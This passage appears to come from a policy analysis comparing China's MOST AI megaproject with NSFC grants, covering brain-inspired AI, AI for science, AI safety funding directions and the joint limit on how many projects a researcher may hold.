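The megaproject team had to analyse high-resolution recordings from across the cerebral cortex and work out how the underlying circuits operate. It would then design networks with features such as memory and sparse coding, in which only a few units are active at once, and develop a theory of how complex networks generalise to new data. The targets were a model with around a million neurons, about ten times better performance in noise, and the same results with roughly a tenth of the labelled data.

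NSFC also funds AI inspired by neuroscience. It has an application code for the subject, and CSET notes that the 2025 guide to its Major Research Plan covered brain-inspired and cognitive models. However, the two funders expect different results. A mathematician could satisfy NSFC with a proof about how large a network's errors will be, while MOST wanted the theory to come with a network that clearly beat earlier ones.

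MOST may also have wanted theory in the megaproject because other tasks could use it. The same call included a brain-inspired chip with more than 200,000 artificial neurons and 20 million connections, but MOST did not require the chip team to use the new networks.

The young-scientist awards of 2022 are harder to tell apart from NSFC grants. MOST set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight projects, with at most 5 million each and no matching funds. The subject was broad, covering theory, algorithms and chip designs for more general AI, and applicants could pick part of it. Two researchers from different disciplines could lead a project together. Men had to be under about 38 and women under about 40. MOST still wanted "tangible" results and a comparison with the current state of the art, but the applicants proposed the targets.

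This is the clearest duplication between the two programmes. A young theorist could have taken the same idea to either. The main difference was the amount of money, since the megaproject's 5 million yuan is about ten times the average General Program grant of 2025. There is no sign that the same proposal won funding from both.

### AI for science

The megaproject was funding AI for science before the government had a joint initiative on it. One task in its August 2022 call let scientists choose their own question, with up to eight projects on subjects such as rare geological disasters, the design of new materials and the genes behind many kinds of cancer. MOST required a scientist from the field, rather than an AI specialist, to lead each project. The same call included a shared computing platform that had to serve at least 100,000 users.

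MOST and NSFC launched their joint initiative in March 2023. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) reported that it covered problems in basic disciplines such as mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy, and practical needs in drug discovery, gene research, breeding and new materials. MOST would speed up work on a national platform for public computing power, encourage institutions to open their data, and bring together teams from different disciplines. Li gives no budget and does not list NSFC's duties separately. The launch is good evidence that the two agencies agreed on a priority, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on who would fund what.

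By 2026 both were funding the subject heavily. The megaproject's first public call that year is entirely about scientific discovery and could support up to 43 projects across six tasks. Besides the scientific agents, data supply and storage, the special office wants tools and datasets for ten disciplines, and software that lets scientific programs run on different Chinese chips. NSFC's plan for the same year includes the data platform already described and generative modelling for scientific computing under complex physical constraints.

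Some of the work divides between developing methods, at NSFC, and turning methods into services, at the megaproject. For example, finding a new way to build physical laws into a generative model is research, while building a file system that must rank among the world's top 20 on a standard speed test is engineering. But teams chosen in the same year would build the services before the methods were finished, because NSFC's data-platform project lasts three years and the megaproject's tasks last two.

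They also overlap on infrastructure. NSFC wants its plan to produce open scientific databases and libraries of physical models and algorithms. The megaproject's data teams must each build at least ten processing tools and one high-quality dataset for their discipline, and its software team must supply at least 20 libraries for mathematics and physics. These products are similar, and some will probably be duplicates. The scientific questions are more varied, so the two programmes can work on AI for physics or biology for years without repeating each other.

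### AI safety

In late 2024 NSFC announced a special programme on the frontiers of data science and AI. NSFC offered 10 to 15 grants, averaging 2 to 3 million yuan each, for work in 2025 and 2026. The total was 35 million yuan in direct costs, but only three of the twelve research directions were mainly about safety and governance. If every direction received an equal share, safety would have received about 9 million. The three directions were:

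- Evaluating the risks of AI agents, both alone and in groups, including attacks on them and threats to privacy.
- Making models controllable from within, by studying why they are vulnerable, examining what individual neurons do, and detecting and correcting abnormal behaviour. This direction also covered watermarks to protect a model's owner.
- Identifying AI-generated content and aligning models with human values. The work included the principles of alignment, tests for fairness, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model on purpose to find its faults.

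The megaproject's 2026 safety task, the contest between three teams, is much narrower and deals only with scientific hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a model presents as fact. The teams' tools must check whether cited papers exist, trace where data came from, and recognise experiments that could not be carried out. The special office wants the tools to detect at least 90 percent of false citations and reduce the average hallucination rate by at least 15 percent without making the model worse at other things. The teams must use the tools in three research fields.

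This differs in kind from NSFC's work on alignment, because a model could cite every paper correctly and still pursue aims that its users do not want. The two are closer on hallucination. NSFC's special programme had one direction on more reliable training data and another that included suppressing hallucinations in industry-specific models. NSFC was mainly trying to prevent errors during training, while the megaproject is meant to catch them afterwards. The NSFC grants end in December 2026, early enough for the megaproject teams to use the results, but the special office does not require them to.

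The megaproject addressed the theory of AI safety before NSFC did. In 2020 MOST commissioned work on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and on defences against inputs altered to fool a model. The methods had to work on at least three common types of deep-learning model with a million parameters or more. In 2024 NSFC still listed incomplete verification and a lack of built-in robustness as problems to solve.

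That doesn't necessarily mean NSFC paid for the same research again. By 2022 MOST wanted teams to train models with more than a hundred billion parameters, and a method that can verify a small network may be useless on a model that large. But theory appeared in the megaproject first and at NSFC later, which is the opposite of the order the usual summary would suggest.

### How the joint limit works

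The main rule connecting the two programmes dates from 28 July 2022, when the offices of MOST, the Ministry of Finance and NSFC issued a notice on coordinating project approval. The three agencies wanted to "prevent duplication and dispersal" (防止重复分散) and to leave researchers enough time for research. From 1 January 2023, a researcher could in principle apply for or hold no more than two projects at once across the programmes on a joint list.

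The list is short, and NSFC repeated it in March 2026 with only small changes:

| Award | Does it count? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|
| AI megaproject and other National Science and Technology Major Projects | Yes, except young-scientist projects | Leaders of projects and sub-projects |
| National Key R&D Program | Yes, except projects for young scientists, small technology firms and international cooperation | Leaders of projects and sub-projects |
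| NSFC Major Program | Yes | Leaders of projects and sub-projects |
| NSFC Basic Science Centers, since renamed as grants for outstanding research groups | Yes | Academic leaders and core members |
| NSFC instrument projects that ministries and other bodies nominate | Yes | Leaders, and participants with senior titles |
| NSFC General Program, Key Program, Major Research Plans and ordinary young-scientist grants | No | Nobody |

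Suppose a professor wants to lead a scientific-agents project in the 2026 megaproject call. She already has a General Program grant and a grant from NSFC's AI Major Research Plan. Neither grant counts toward the joint limit, so the new application is her first project under it.

If she also leads a sub-project in NSFC's Major Program, the application brings her total to two, which is still allowed. If she is a core member of a Basic Science Center as well, her total rises to three, and the agency would reject the application at the formal check, before expert review. She could apply again once one of the other projects had ended. NYU Shanghai explains that projects finished by 31 May 2026 do not count for this call.

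Pending applications also use up places. The 2022 notice therefore tells agencies to report results promptly and update the national database, so that rejected applicants can apply elsewhere.

A stricter rule applies within the directed programmes. If the professor already led a sub-project under the National Key R&D Program, she could not lead a megaproject application, even though she would have only two projects in total. Leaving the sub-project would not make her eligible.

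The joint limit hardly affects the overlaps described above. NSFC's Major Research Plan, its 2024 special programme and the megaproject's awards for young scientists do not count towards it. One person could study hallucination with an NSFC grant and build a detection tool for the megaproject, and would use at most one of the two places the limit allows. NSFC also limits how many of its own grants a person can hold, but this does not stop another agency from funding the same subject.

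The rule protects researchers' time and spreads large projects among more people, but it does not prevent two agencies from funding identical work by different teams.

### Who checks the topics

The agencies also promised in the 2022 notice to check jointly for duplication (联合查重), keep each programme to its own role, and avoid funding the same work twice. These steps would coordinate topics, but the notice covers them in a single closing paragraph, with no timetable and no definition of a duplicate, whereas the limit on individuals has detailed rules and a penalty for evading them.

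NSFC relies partly on applicants to identify overlap. Anyone who applied to its 2024 special programme while holding a related project from another state programme had to explain how the two projects differed and how they were connected. This requirement could reveal that a team was seeking funding twice for the same research, but not that researchers at another university were doing the same work for the megaproject.

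The National Key R&D Program has the firmest rules on topics. Before a responsible unit publishes a call, it must check the draft for duplicates in the national science-management database. NSFC adopted this procedure in January 2025 for the programmes it runs. Under NSFC's rules, the scientific department in charge drafts the call, the planning bureau has it checked, and the department revises it. NSFC then asks for public comments and consults its advisory committee before its Party leadership approves the final text. The rules also require staff to coordinate these programmes with NSFC's own large grants and avoid repetition.

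This topic planning happens mostly within NSFC. The people who write such a call work in the departments that manage ordinary grants, so they should know what NSFC already funds. The AI megaproject has a different office and different rules, and no public document shows whether that office compares its tasks with NSFC's AI grants before publishing them.

NSFC has also taken on work of the kind that is supposed to set the megaprojects apart. It is responsible for the megaproject on brain science and brain-inspired research, and issued that programme's 2026 call on 6 March. The call has at least 32 directions, and NSFC normally plans to fund one project in each. Companies can apply, and applications go through the national system on MOST's website. NSFC asks for written commitments where a direction includes a practical demonstration or needs outside money.

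This creates another possible overlap, because MOST also funded "brain-inspired" research through the AI megaproject in 2020. NSFC may be well placed to prevent duplication between the brain megaproject and its own grants. Whether it can do the same for the AI megaproject depends on how much information the special office shares with it.

### Is the overlap a problem?

The 2014 reform was meant to end the same problem on a much larger scale. It created five groups, of which Bai and colleagues regard only NSFC as specifically for basic research. The AI megaproject also includes theory tasks, which shows that the new groups have not kept to this division.

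Bai and colleagues are at least as worried about competition as about duplication. Universities and state research institutes do increasingly similar work and apply for the same grants. NSFC received 281,200 applications in 2020, which by their estimate took experts 1.4 to 1.9 million hours to review. A second programme for the same subject gives researchers another chance of funding but also adds proposals to write and review. Bai and colleagues would like more stable funding for long-term research, which neither NSFC's ordinary grants nor the megaproject's two-year tasks provide.

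Goodrich (2026), in *Inside China’s “AI for Science” Strategy*, sees more order in AI for science. He calls the effort "highly coordinated" and places its policies under MOST. He writes that MOST's leadership helps research institutions get computing resources concentrated in technology companies, while NSFC funds exploratory work on new topics. He also thinks that scientists led the effort at first and that government bodies later bureaucratised it. But his evidence for coordination is mostly the joint launch and the agencies' shared aims, and he does not compare the projects each agency funded.

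Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute for research on China, takes a similar view of NSFC's own calls. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises her comment that the individual grants are fairly small but belong to a systematic effort to bring AI into many sciences, including fusion energy and biomanufacturing. That seems to describe the government's direction accurately, but many agencies can follow the same direction and still repeat each other's work.

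There is a good case for funding the same subject through both programmes, because nobody knows in advance which approach to AI will work, and the people who decide what to fund in each programme make different mistakes. NSFC's reviewers may turn down an ambitious system because it contains little new science, while the people who write a megaproject task may never think of an idea that a young theorist would have proposed. The government already accepts this argument within the megaproject, where it sometimes pays two or three teams to do the same task by different methods.

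Goodrich cites a January 2026 study that found heavy use of AI tools in the natural sciences was associated with less originality in papers and drew research towards subjects that already had large datasets. The megaproject's 2026 tasks could strengthen that tendency because they depend on large datasets and on services with many users. Open NSFC grants can still fund research on questions for which no dataset exists.

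The argument for overlap is much weaker for infrastructure. Competing explanations of why a model fails can both be useful even if one is wrong, but incompatible data platforms mostly create extra work for the scientists who have to use them. The special office imposes common standards only on its own teams, so a joint check on topics would probably save the most money in infrastructure.
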